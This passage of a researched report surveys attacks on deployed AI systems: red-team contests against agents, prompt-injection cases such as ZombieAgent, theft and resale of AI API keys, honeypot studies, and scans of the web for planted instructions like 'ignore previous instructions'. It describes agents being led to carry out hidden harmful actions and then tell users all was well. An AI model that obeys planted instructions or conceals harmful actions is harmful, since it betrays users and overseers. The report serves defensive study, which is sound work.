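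Babo also showed that the attack could persist and leak later conversations, and that it could spread to other victims. Radware reported ZombieAgent to OpenAI in September 2025, OpenAI fixed it in mid-December, and Radware published the details on 8 January 2026.

ATLAS classes these attacks as "demonstrated" because researchers made them work on a real product. No criminal is known to have used either one, but this is only weak evidence that nobody did, because victims would have had little chance of noticing. Better evidence about criminals comes from scans of the web for planted instructions and from the trade in injection tools.

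### How agents fare under deliberate attack

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes the largest public test up to that time, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Gray Swan, a security firm that runs hacking contests, and the UK government's AI Security Institute offered $171,800 in prizes to people who could make AI agents break their rules. The 22 models worked in 44 simulated settings with pretend tools and data. In one, an attacker got a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. Contestants could attack directly in the chat or plant text in data that the agent would read. They didn't know which company's model they were attacking.

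Almost 2,000 contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of them, about 3.4%, succeeded. The organisers calculated their own success rates per chat session, which can contain several attempts. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. The comparison is rough because contestants chose where to use each method, but the gap is wide. Every model eventually failed on every kind of forbidden behaviour.

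The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models. A single try produced violations in 20% to 60% of the behaviours tested, depending on the model, and for most models ten tries raised the rate to nearly 100%. These figures describe the worst case, in which the attacker already has a collection of proven attacks.

The later contest, which Dziemian and colleagues describe, used only indirect injection and had stricter criteria for success. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and then give the user a final answer with no sign of it. The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer, and a model's resistance to attack depended more on which company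 made it than on its score on a hard science test.

Contestants could see the conversation and knew which action to trigger. A real criminal would usually have to guess both, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the contestants' success rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn.

A low success rate per attempt offers less protection if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, an attacker would have a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. But real attempts are not independent. In a separate Gray Swan test, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, "very strong" attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate for 100 would have been about 99%. Some targets evidently resist however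 often the attacker tries, while others fail within a few attempts.

Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time in one test and 4.7% in another. The rate was 2.5% when Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks that had already beaten at least one model. The model was the same each time but the attackers' skill differed, so a success rate means little without a description of the attackers.

Developers publish the results of their own attack tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat compared results from the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface by clicking around the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, and safeguards lowered it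 only to 57.1%. A company choosing an agent should therefore ask for the figure that matches its intended use.

Newer models have improved on some tests. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that attacks on Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest success rate yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark, although the model's scores on coding and computer-use safety fell between those of two earlier Claude models. *INFUSE* (October 2026), a benchmark covering a wider range of models, including older and cheaper ones, found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded when a language model judged the results and 15.4% when fixed rules did. Failed attacks can also do damage, because the planted text distracts the agent from its work. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini completed 77.5% of its tasks normally and 62.6% under attack.

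Testing is also moving closer to real products. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the indirect-injection contest ran six times between late 2025 and August 2026, and Gray Swan has started a three-week bug bounty against agents as companies sell them. The bounty should be more informative about deployed systems, because a product includes the vendor's filters and permission settings as well as the model.

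### Defences and where they fail

The most obvious defence is to train the model to resist, or to filter suspicious text before the model reads it. This lowers the success rate, but some attacks still work and attackers can search for them. Published results for these defences are also hard to trust, because designers often test against a fixed list of old attacks, while actual attackers look for new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest in which people attacked five defences across ten models, with $200 for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge. Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers who adapt to a defence have easily beaten ones that had reported an attack success rate of zero.

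Limiting permissions is more dependable, because ordinary code can enforce the limits whatever the model does. The electricity company's payment function could take the customer's identity from the login and pay only into a bank account already on file. Nothing written in a letter could change those rules, and a similar rule would have protected Instagram's users.

Some agents are useful only because they have broad access. An assistant that sorts email must be able to read it, and the ShadowLeak attack needed only that access and the ability to open a web address. Narrow permissions can also allow harm. In one contest scenario, planted text made an email assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. A permission system would have allowed this because marking messages as read is part of the assistant's job.

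Companies can also require a person to approve risky actions. This works best for rare, serious and easily understood steps, such as a large payment. If an agent asks forty times a day, people stop reading the requests. The person also depends on the agent for information, and contestants regularly got agents to do harm and then report that all was well. The full log would reveal the harm, but few users read long logs. In Meta's case, an employee approving resets would have seen a username and an email address and, without the missing check, could not have identified the requester any better than the assistant did.

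Asking for approval also doesn't protect users if the software fails to check that the approval came from them. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that the firm Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant waited for the user to click before it started any of nine built-in tasks but didn't check that the click was real. Another browser extension could fake a click and have the assistant read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw more severe for users who had turned on "Act without asking" mode, in which the assistant read this data silently.

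Dziemian and colleagues want developers to separate trusted from untrusted text in a system's design, so that what an agent reads can't control what it does. In one such design, a model that sees only the owner's request writes the plan. A second model, with no tools, reads the letter and returns a few facts in a fixed form, such as a name, a date and an amount. Ordinary code passes only these facts to the next step, so a hidden order to issue a refund doesn't reach it.

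This is a stronger protection than training, but an agent that has to settle its plan before reading anything can't handle a request like "deal with whatever this email asks for". False information can also get through in the permitted form. If a letter gives a new bank account for a customer's refunds, the second model will correctly report the account number, and the company still has to find out whether the customer wrote the letter.

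## Who attacks AI systems, and what do they want?

The people who hijacked Instagram accounts through Meta's assistant wanted different things. Some took short usernames that they could sell and others posted pro-Iranian images, yet they all used the same trick. The method of an attack rarely settles who carried it out or why. The answer has to come from other evidence, which varies a lot in quality:

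- With a conviction or guilty plea, a court has accepted the facts or the defendant has admitted them. Complaints and indictments are weaker because they give only one side, but courts can punish lawyers who invent things in them.
- Forensic reports, by the victim or its investigators, draw on logs. They are usually good on what the attacker did and poor on who the attacker was.
- Security companies often attribute attacks to a particular group. They see a great deal, but they seldom publish all their evidence, and they sell protection against the people they describe.
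- Attackers also make claims about themselves, which cost nothing and may be false.

### What criminals take

Most of the good evidence concerns criminals. According to *अब डेटा नहीं, AI की चाबी चुरा रहे साइबर अपराधी*, the Hindi newspaper Jagran's summary of Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, thieves sell stolen AI logins, use them for their own work, or use them to make their activity look like a legitimate customer's.

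In March 2026 an attacker stole an API key from METR, a non-profit that tests how capable AI models are, through an agent that a researcher had accidentally left exposed (METR, 2026). Over three weeks the attacker used up credits worth about $600,000. The surge didn't stand out because METR's own experiments use so many credits, and no bill arrived because the models' developer had provided the credits for free. There was also no way to put a spending limit on the key. METR reconstructed the theft in detail but doesn't know who the thief was, or whether they used the credits themselves or sold them.

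In May METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. They seemed to be after money, and METR thinks they may have wanted access to frontier models, the most capable ones. AI companies let METR test some models before release, so it would be a good place to seek that access. The hackers tried stolen passwords, sent deceptive messages to staff and used AI agents to search for weaknesses. As far as METR can tell, they got no private data.

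Some thieves and spies want computing power. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reports that in April 2026 an attacker used an exposed GitHub token to start costly graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, at a victim's expense. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google suspects UNC6508, an espionage group linked to China, of running AI models inside cloud accounts it has already broken into. SiliconANGLE adds that these are open-weight models, which anyone can download, so no AI company can monitor the group's prompts. The victims may have had no AI systems of their own.

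Other criminals want something the owner will pay to keep private. A group stole one healthcare organisation's drug research and AI model and threatened to publish both, according to SiliconANGLE. Backups don't help against this threat, because a company can't take back a model once anyone can download it. Criminals can also use AI software as a way into the rest of a company. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from Google Threat Intelligence Group, covers this kind of attack by groups including TeamPCP, which was behind the March attack on LiteLLM. In forensic data from such attacks, Google's analysts found intruders trying to move from the AI software into the wider network for purposes that included extortion and ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

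Criminals steal many AI logins without specifically looking for them. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a collection of stolen data that appeared on Telegram in August 2026. Okta, the login-software company where Kirk works, found that infostealers, which criminals spread through things like doctored video games, had collected the data indiscriminately from 5,871 computers in 162 countries. The collection held thousands of working login sessions for technology and AI companies, but only dozens of working API keys. Okta's counts for Google, Microsoft and Amazon cover their general logins too, so they include people who may never have used those companies' AI.

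### Storm-2139

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a network that resold access to its Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses rent OpenAI's models. The fullest account is Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), submitted to a federal court in Virginia that February. The case is civil, and the complaint's claims are allegations, not findings.

Microsoft noticed in late July 2024 that someone was using its customers' API keys to make images its rules prohibited. The keys belonged to several businesses, including some in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and Microsoft doesn't know how the thieves got all of them.

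Users of the network typed a description of a picture into a program called de3u, which took no technical skill. De3u passed the request to a reverse proxy, a server that relays traffic for others. The proxy added a stolen key and forwarded the request, so Microsoft's computers treated it as a paying customer's. De3u also tried to stop Microsoft's system from rewording requests for safety, and it showed users when a filter had refused one, which helped them learn what would get through. The network produced thousands of harmful images this way, many of them sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

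Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network's members into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often with different levels of service and payment; and users. It names four people, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft dropped a fifth person, in Illinois, from the civil suit in case of criminal proceedings. Four of the seven alleged users made abusive images of celebrities. The other three don't seem to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules, so they may only have wanted a free image generator.

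Microsoft first filed the lawsuit in December 2024, against ten unknown people. After the court let Microsoft seize a website that the network depended on, members guessed at each other's real names, posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and in several cases apparently wrote to those lawyers to blame somebody else. One email described a proxy with more than 3,500 users and the possible theft of millions from Azure, but this is very weak evidence because it comes from an anonymous person with a grudge. In the complaint, Microsoft says only that the stolen service was worth more than $5,000, the loss it must show under the computer-crime law.

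Microsoft took the quarrelling as a sign that lawsuits are a powerful deterrent. They may well have deterred these people, but the trade as a whole grew.

### The resale market in 2026

No lawsuit or arrest on the scale of the Storm-2139 case seems to have followed in 2026, but many others are in the same business. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports Google analysts' findings from break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. One group of criminals breaks into companies, and another runs "LLM Mixers", services that pool the stolen access and sell subscriptions to it.

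A service called Jet Night sells what it describes as unlimited access to the best models. One of its suppliers used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours. This left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges, about the price of 16,000 monthly Jet Night subscriptions. Jet Night has announced several outages on Telegram, probably because victims had found the break-ins and cancelled the keys. In another case, the attacker registered a web address that looked like it belonged to one of the victim's own machines, and used it to channel the company's AI access to a reseller called newapi.pro.

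The evidence from Mandiant's cases is good on the thefts. It doesn't identify the people who run the shops.

*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), a report from the security company Pillar, describes a scanner that looks for AI servers without passwords, a validator that tests which models they run and how well they answer, and silver.inc, a marketplace that resold access to more than 30 AI providers and took PayPal as well as cryptocurrency. Pillar observed the scanning and testing through honeypots, which are decoy servers that record what attackers do. It traced the marketplace to someone who uses the name "Hecker", mainly because the marketplace's administration page showed visitors that name. The page also had technical records in common with another service that people had accused of attacking its competitors.

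This probably links the two services, but it gives us only a nickname. The connection between the scanner and the shop is also looser than it appears. Testing followed public scanning by two to eight hours on average, and Cohen and Fogel concede that the shop may have been reading other people's scan results.

The prices come from different years and different kinds of seller. AI companies usually charge by the token, a short piece of text unrelated to the access tokens that thieves steal. Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* describes an earlier generation of proxies, one of which drew on hundreds of keys, many of them probably stolen. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) covers a service that, by its own account, buys nothing and steals no keys.

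| Service | Price | Likely source of the access | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proxy sold through an online shop | $30 for 30 days | Probably stolen keys | Sysdig |
| silver.inc | 40–60% below the official price | Servers left open | Cohen and Fogel |
| Poison Claude | 5–15% of the official price per token | Free credits for new accounts | The Hacker News |
| Jet Night | About $60 a month, against $100–250 officially | Stolen keys | Help Net Security |

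Mandiant had a victim whose keys Jet Night was using. This is better evidence against Jet Night than its prices, which are so far below the official ones that Google thinks it could only make a profit with stolen keys. Poison Claude charges even less without needing stolen keys. It collects the $100 credits that Amazon's cloud business gives to new accounts and sends its customers' requests through those accounts. Start-ups can get much more, up to $350,000 from Google and $100,000 from Anthropic, according to Kirk, so resellers set up accounts for fake companies in bulk. At one AI video company that offered free trials, Okta recorded over 105,000 automated attempts to sign up in a month, from just 251 internet addresses.

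Hackaday's *Cheap AI Token Resellers* (2026) lists more ways to get tokens for free. Fraudsters run up a bill and leave no valid card to pay it, or pay and then reverse the charge. They also take over badly written support chatbots and use them to answer their own customers' requests. Only the chatbot takeover is an attack on a company's deployed AI system. Fake trials and payment fraud cheat the AI provider and should not count as breaches, even though the same resellers sell the tokens.

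Unit 42, the incident response team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the resellers "transfer stations" and says many of their customers are software developers who want cheap access. Many of the advertisements are in Chinese, on ordinary marketplaces such as Taobao, because people in China can't directly use the leading American models. Some customers may not realise they are buying anything illicit. The reseller can read everything they send and may pass it to a weaker model than the one they paid for.

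Unit 42 also warns that states could use these services to train their own models cheaply. Some evidence supports this, although it concerns companies more than governments. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese AI firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's abilities on an industrial scale to improve their own models. Anthropic competes with all three, so its accusation needs the same caution as any vendor's.

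Other buyers are hackers. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a tool sold on criminal forums that searches for weaknesses by itself and runs on stolen keys. Bitsight, the security firm that found the tool, also measured a 67% rise in forum discussion of AI agents, though criminals' actual use of agents may lag behind their discussion of them.

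The size of the market is hard to judge, and nobody has published a total. A mistake by Poison Claude's operators revealed that it had 881 users, 872 of them active, and a similar service had nearly 970. These are tiny businesses, yet Unit 42 says that transfer stations can generate tens of millions of calls a day. These findings could both be true if a few customers are resellers or run automated software.

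The loss figures also need careful reading. Google, Unit 42 and Okta each mention a victim charged nearly $1 million, but it isn't clear whether these are three victims or one. Kirk's other example, a software architect with an unexpected $25,000 bill, may be more typical, since large bills are more likely to be reported. The speed of the thefts is well supported, though. Google's analysts found charges of over $100,000 in a day, and Unit 42 has seen attackers connect a stolen login to a transfer station within minutes.

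Google expects criminals to prefer LLMjacking to cryptojacking, the older practice of using hacked computers to mine cryptocurrency. Mining makes money slowly, while a stolen key can be on sale the same day. Companies that don't use AI are exposed too. In several of Mandiant's cases, the cloud provider's AI services were switched off in the victim's account until the intruders turned them on. A survey of only companies with chatbots would miss these victims.

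### Criminals and prompt injection

All of these businesses depend on keys, logins and open servers. Criminals have been much slower to attack AI systems through the text they read, a method called indirect prompt injection. The best evidence that this is changing is an advertisement for attack tools. In the summer of 2026 the email-security company Proofpoint reported that criminals on closed forums were developing tools for indirect prompt injection and selling them from about $150 a month.

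Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. The instructions may be in white text on a white background, as in the ShadowLeak attack on ChatGPT, or in an image's description, which a browser normally doesn't display. Some sellers plan to put hidden instructions in online advertisements, so that they would appear on pages the criminals don't control.

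Attackers can also hide instructions in a calendar invitation. Many calendars add an invitation before the recipient has accepted it, so an assistant that later summarises the week's meetings reads the hidden instructions along with the agenda. In the example Proofpoint saw, the attacker told the assistant to send out files and then delete the instructions.

It is unclear whether any of this works. Proofpoint doubts that an agent would read the text in one of the PDF files, because of where the tool had put it. The same file passed a check by VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus programs, but that isn't surprising, since the file contained only a sentence. A seller's advertisement shows that somebody hopes to find buyers, but not that the buyers have stolen anything.

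Proofpoint cites one real use, which Unit 42 found earlier in 2026. A scam website contained hidden text meant to persuade the AI systems that review online advertisements to approve it. These systems are a sensible target for criminals because they read whatever an advertiser submits, and the advertiser gains from approval alone, without having to extract any data.

Proofpoint thinks the start has been slow because criminals still do well by deceiving people and have little reason to change. It expects that to shift as companies use more agents. The explanation fits the Meta case, where the hijackers needed no hidden text. But Proofpoint would also have trouble seeing a successful injection inside a company that isn't its customer, so poor visibility may explain part of the apparent slowness.

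### Hacktivists

The most thoroughly documented hacktivist case turned out not to involve a hacktivist group. In 2024 a group called NullBulge published a huge number of Disney's internal messages. Red Sky Alliance's *Disney Thief Pleaded Guilty* quotes its description of itself as hacktivists "protecting artists' rights and ensuring fair compensation" for their work. Many artists object to AI image generators trained on their work, so the cause was plausible.

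The U.S. Attorney's Office's May 2025 press release, *Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee’s Computer*, describes what Ryan Mitchell Kramer, 25, admitted in a plea agreement. In early 2024, Kramer posted a program on GitHub and elsewhere that supposedly helped people make AI art. It contained a malicious file that gave him access to the computers of those who installed it. 404 Media's *Man Who Hacked Disney With Malicious AI Tool Pleads Guilty* reports that he targeted users of ComfyUI, a popular interface for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Users extend ComfyUI with functions written by strangers.

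A Disney employee was among those who installed the program in April or May. Kramer found the employee's saved passwords, used them to enter Disney's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and downloaded about 1.1 terabytes from thousands of channels. In July, Kramer wrote to the employee, claiming to be a member of a Russian hacktivist group, and threatened to publish everything. The employee didn't reply, so on 12 July Kramer published the Disney files, along with the employee's bank, medical and personal records.

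By Kramer's own admission, then, the Russian group was a fiction. Kramer hasn't admitted that the concern for artists was one too, because neither charge depended on it. One was for entering a computer and taking information, and the other for threatening to damage a computer. Yona, in *Man Pleads Guilty To Disney Slack Hack Attack*, concludes that the motives are unclear. (Some reports, such as SecurityWeek's *Man Admits Hacking Disney and Leaking Data Disguised as Hacktivist*, said that Kramer had pleaded guilty. At that point Kramer had agreed to.)

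Kramer most likely wanted to frighten the victim into responding, and used a cause and a nationality to seem more dangerous. Kramer had no way of knowing that a Disney employee would install the program, so the attack on Disney was probably opportunistic, and publishing an employee's medical records does nothing for artists. The stated motive still has some plausibility, because someone who hated AI art might well attack the people who make it, and the prosecutors' announcement mentions threats but no demand for money.

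It is also doubtful whether this was a breach of an AI system, since Kramer used AI software only to gain access and then took passwords and a company's messages.

A few other people and groups have attacked AI companies or products to make a point. In November 2023 a group called Anonymous Sudan said it had knocked ChatGPT offline because of OpenAI's links with Israel, and OpenAI did report traffic that looked like an attempt to flood its servers. Flooding a service doesn't give the attacker access to it, so this was not a breach. In July 2025 somebody got an instruction to delete users' files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon Q, a coding assistant. The person told reporters that they had made the instruction faulty on purpose and wanted to expose Amazon's poor security. Amazon said no customer had lost anything. This was a real intrusion into a deployed AI product,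 but the only evidence of the motive is the attacker's own account.

Opponents of AI can also poison the data that models learn from. The best-known tool for this is Nightshade, which researchers at the University of Chicago released in January 2024. It makes small changes to a picture so that a model trained on many such pictures learns to confuse, say, dogs with cats. Artists apply it to their own work before posting it, so they don't break into anything, and it is hard to call them intruders if an AI company collects the pictures without permission. It isn't publicly known whether Nightshade has ever damaged a commercial model.

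### Extremists, and what happened to Tay

People who worry about extremists and chatbots often mention Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016. Tay imitated a teenager and learned partly from what people wrote to it. Users of the forum 4chan and others organised to send it racist material, and found that it would repeat whatever they told it to. It soon praised Hitler, and Microsoft took it down within a day. Microsoft called this a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability.

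The people who attacked Tay did it by sending messages, without breaking into a server. The same attack would achieve much less today because most chatbots don't update themselves from strangers' messages during conversations. We can't tell how many of the attackers were committed racists and how many thought it was funny, because their messages would have looked the same.

Extremists use AI. In 2024, supporters of Islamic State circulated news bulletins with AI-generated presenters. According to US prosecutors, the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs in May 2025 had used an AI chat program to research explosives. In both cases, extremists used AI systems as ordinary customers do, or perhaps bypassed their safeguards, but nobody broke into someone else's AI system.

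Documented break-ins of that kind seem to be very few, and there is no well-known case of a violent extremist group breaching a deployed AI system. But the records may understate extremists' involvement. An extremist who sold stolen AI keys to raise money would appear in most records as a criminal, and so would a hacker who sold an extremist group what it wanted. At least one hacker has supplied an extremist group with ordinary stolen data. In 2015 Ardit Ferizi, a hacker from Kosovo, broke into an American retailer's server, picked out the details of about 1,300 US military and government staff, and gave them to Islamic State, which published them as a list of targets. A court sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

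The case also suggests that an extremist might attack the electricity company's chatbot to get the home addresses in its customer accounts. Extremists have little need to hack anything to make propaganda, because free image and video generators already produce what they want.

An insider seems to have come closer than any known extremist to taking over a major chatbot for political purposes. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation to make it give a particular response on a political topic. If that is accurate, somebody took control of a system with millions of users by editing a few lines of text. The only source for this account is xAI, which didn't name the person or explain their motive, and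 which had good reason to blame an individual.

### Who is really behind an attack?

Kramer was one American pretending to be a Russian group, but state hackers have also pretended to be individuals. In 2016 someone using the name Guccifer 2.0 claimed to be a lone Romanian hacker and took credit for stealing emails from the US Democratic Party. Two years later American prosecutors charged twelve Russian military intelligence officers over the theft and said they had invented Guccifer 2.0. The false identity let Russia publish the emails while denying that it had them.

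Experts can also be too quick to suspect a government. Several security researchers thought Anonymous Sudan was a front for the Russian state, because it supported Russian causes and seemed too well equipped for a few amateurs. In October 2024 US prosecutors charged two Sudanese brothers with running it. An indictment doesn't prove guilt, but it is better evidence than a guess based on the group's politics.

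Security companies' labels can make a group sound better understood than it is. Google gives a cluster of activity a name beginning with UNC, for "uncategorised", when it hasn't yet tied the cluster to a known group. UNC6508, for example, is a set of break-ins that appear to be the work of the same people. Microsoft uses "Storm" and a number in a similar way, and some of the people behind the aliases in Storm-2139 were identified only through a lawsuit.

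AI makes the problem worse by providing the cover that Anthropic describes. Suppose the electricity company's key ends up in Jet Night's pool. Over one weekend, a developer in Shanghai might use it to fix a website, another customer to make sexual images, and a third to look for weaknesses in a hospital's network. The hospital's investigators would trace the attack to the electricity company, whose logs would show thousands of requests with a valid key, all from the same proxy.

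## How often is an AI system attacked once it is online?

Honeypots give the most direct measure of how often strangers try to use an AI server. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact one, so its owner doesn't have to separate attackers from customers. Elzer and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark set up honeypots that imitated Ollama.

Four decoys ran for 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026. Two were in a commercial data centre in Frankfurt and two were on the university's network. None of them ran a real model. In each place, one decoy gave fixed replies, while the other kept track of what a visitor had done, solved simple sums and repeated words on request. All four paused before replying, as a real model would.

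The decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses, an average of 866 requests per decoy per day. The fixed-reply decoy in Frankfurt got about 1,860 a day, and the more responsive one at the university got about 240.

| What the sender wanted | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The software version or details of the models | 230,841 | 79.4% |
| Use of a model | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| To download, create, upload or delete a model | 3,983 | 1.4% |

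Most of the traffic was therefore only an attempt to find out what was on the server. Criminals do this before an attack, but so do search engines such as Shodan and Censys, and academics who study the internet.

The attempts to use a model were mostly trivial too. More than 31,000 prompts were arithmetic questions, such as seven times eight. The senders probably wanted to check whether a real model was answering and how good it was. The resale network that Pillar described tests servers in a similar way, but a curious student might send the same question. Only 19 prompts asked for something plainly harmful, such as a recipe for methamphetamine.

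### Signs of hostile intent

Requests to change the models on a server are more suspicious, because someone who is only counting servers has no need to change anything. But the total of 3,983 is easy to misread. All but 151 were download requests, which came from just 45 addresses, and 94% of them went to a single decoy, the more responsive one in Frankfurt. More than half asked for models whose names suggested a test, with words like "nonexistent" and "probe", so the senders seem to have been checking whether the server would carry out their requests.

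A few smaller counts are better evidence of an attack:

- In 55 requests, the sender gave a file location where the name of a model should be. The locations were ones where servers keep cloud logins, private keys and passwords.
- In 29 requests, the sender created a new model under the name of an official one. On a real server, anyone who later asked for the official model could have got the attacker's version.
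- In 27 requests, the sender planted instructions for the model to ask its users for Bitcoin. Elzer and colleagues call this "begware".

These add up to at most 111 requests, or about one in 2,600. Other senders tried to install cryptocurrency-mining software or get the model to read and write files.

Some of the hostile traffic may still have come from testers. One sender, using a Russian internet provider, tried many kinds of attack in a row and named the models after entries in the public register of software flaws, including some that were unrelated or didn't exist. An automated security test would explain this at least as well as attempted theft, since a thief has no obvious reason to label an attack this way.

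The closest thing to political activity was a character called Drakonchik, whose name appeared in five requests. One version of its instructions described an AI with a soul that would recruit students and researchers to a "sovereign" AI movement before the army drafted them. The character could be the work of a campaigner, a fraudster or someone having fun.

The Danish decoys had no secrets to steal, so they couldn't show what an intruder does next. Wiz ran decoys that could for 90 days, imitating LiteLLM and several tools for building agents. According to Cyber Security News' *Hackers Target AI Infrastructure With RCE, Prompt Injection and API Key Theft* (2026), intruders searched the computer's memory for LiteLLM's master key, which may be there even if no file contains it. They also installed cryptocurrency miners, in one case inside a hidden folder named to look like part of Claude. The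 article gives no totals, so it is little help in estimating how often intruders do these things.

### Why an address is not an attacker

The 2,793 internet addresses in the Danish study could represent far fewer people, because one person can use hundreds of addresses by renting servers. An address identifies a connection, so hundreds of people in an office can also share one.

About 65% of the addresses contacted only one of the four decoys, and 8% contacted all four. Elzer and colleagues suggest that either few people scan the internet widely, or scanners divide the work among many addresses. The typical address sent a decoy two or three requests. One address sent 63,690 to a single decoy, which is 22% of everything the study recorded, so without it the average number of "attacks" per day would have been about a fifth lower.

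GreyNoise, a security firm that monitors internet scanning, had the same problem on a larger scale. Its Ollama decoys recorded 91,403 sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Two IP addresses accounted for 80,469 of them in eleven days, while looking for badly configured servers that would give them free access to commercial models. GreyNoise thinks this was the work of a professional, because the same addresses had a history of trying to exploit more than 200 other flaws. That history is reasonable evidence, but GreyNoise's further argument, that so many requests represent an investment, is weaker. A simple program on a cheap rented server could manage the rate, which was about one session every 12 seconds.

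The other campaign came from 62 IP addresses in 27 countries and tried to make the decoys connect to outside servers. GreyNoise thinks it was probably run by security researchers or people hoping for bug bounties.

HIVE-AI, a decoy system by Yáñez and Tobón, imitated five AI services, including OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Ollama, at one site. It received 16,682 requests from 1,229 addresses in 20 days, or 834 requests a day. That is very close to the Danish average for one decoy, but probably by chance, because the Danish decoys differed widely from one another. HIVE-AI received about 14 requests per address, compared with 104 in Denmark.

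Elzer and colleagues describe HIVE-AI's total as "attack requests" and their own as "interactions". "Interactions" is the safer word for both. A headline could easily have described their own total as 290,000 attacks on AI.

### How many servers are open?

The count of 152,137 open Ollama servers over 362 days comes from *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026). Every day from February 2025 to February 2026, except three when the collection failed, the researchers tried Ollama's usual port on every IPv4 address, the older and more common type of internet address. When a server answered as Ollama would, they asked for its version and list of models.

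Scans on the last day found 16,059 exposed Ollama instances. In the same month, LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reported 12,269 from a separate scan. Counts over longer periods are much higher. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, found 175,000 over 293 days. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) cites an even higher estimate from the security firm Cyera.

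| Open Ollama servers | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 12,269 | February 2026 | LeakIX |
| 16,059 | 13 February 2026 | Xu and colleagues |
| Nearly 20,000 | A snapshot in 2026 | Shodan |
| 152,137 | 362 days | Xu and colleagues |
| 175,000 | 293 days | SentinelLABS |
| Over 300,000 | Published May 2026 | Cyera, through ThaiCERT |

The long-period totals count addresses, and a rented cloud machine may get a new address whenever its owner restarts it, so the same server can be counted many times. Xu and colleagues saw 26.4% of their addresses on only one day and half of them on five days or fewer. About 770 addresses appeared each day and a similar number disappeared. A better estimate of how many servers an attacker could reach at any one time is between 12,000 and 20,000. SentinelLABS likewise found that a core of 23,000 machines produced most of the activity it saw.

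Some of these servers may be decoys, since a good imitation of Ollama would pass the test. The most common version over the year was 0.1.33, released in 2024 just before Ollama fixed a serious flaw that let attackers run their own commands. Xu and colleagues think people install Ollama and then neglect it, which is plausible, but a security team trying to attract attackers might well pick the same version.

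Owners often neglect to update their servers. For each of five flaws, the researchers tracked the addresses running a version from before the fix. At most 2.9% of them had updated by the end of the study. Far more went offline, so the share of outdated servers can fall even when few owners update.

Counting open servers also creates some of the traffic that decoys record. Xu and colleagues asked each server for its version and its list of models, and half the requests in the Danish study were for the same two things. The Xu scan had ended by then, but LeakIX says it scans continuously, and others do too.

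### Instructions planted on web pages

The Danish decoys recorded no indirect prompt injection, which is unsurprising because they didn't read any outside content. Several teams have looked for such attacks by searching the public web for planted instructions.

The best count of prompt injections on web pages is in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026). The paper searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases like "ignore previous instructions". It found 27,860 matches. More than half were harmless, often because the page was a tutorial or an article about prompt injection. The remaining 12,075 were on 9,676 pages at 285 sites, or about one page in 124,000 and one site in 87,000.

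Site operators had planted 81% of these themselves. Many wanted to spoil the results of programs that copy their pages, for example by telling any AI to return random numbers. Others forbade AI companies to train on their work, or tried to catch people using AI to fill in a form. It is debatable whether a blogger who does this is attacking anyone, since the blogger didn't invite the program.

Adding pages found through Shodan and Censys brought the total to 15,387 planted instructions. About 1,500 were meant to improve somebody's reputation, such as demands for a positive review, and only 13 were meant to steal data.

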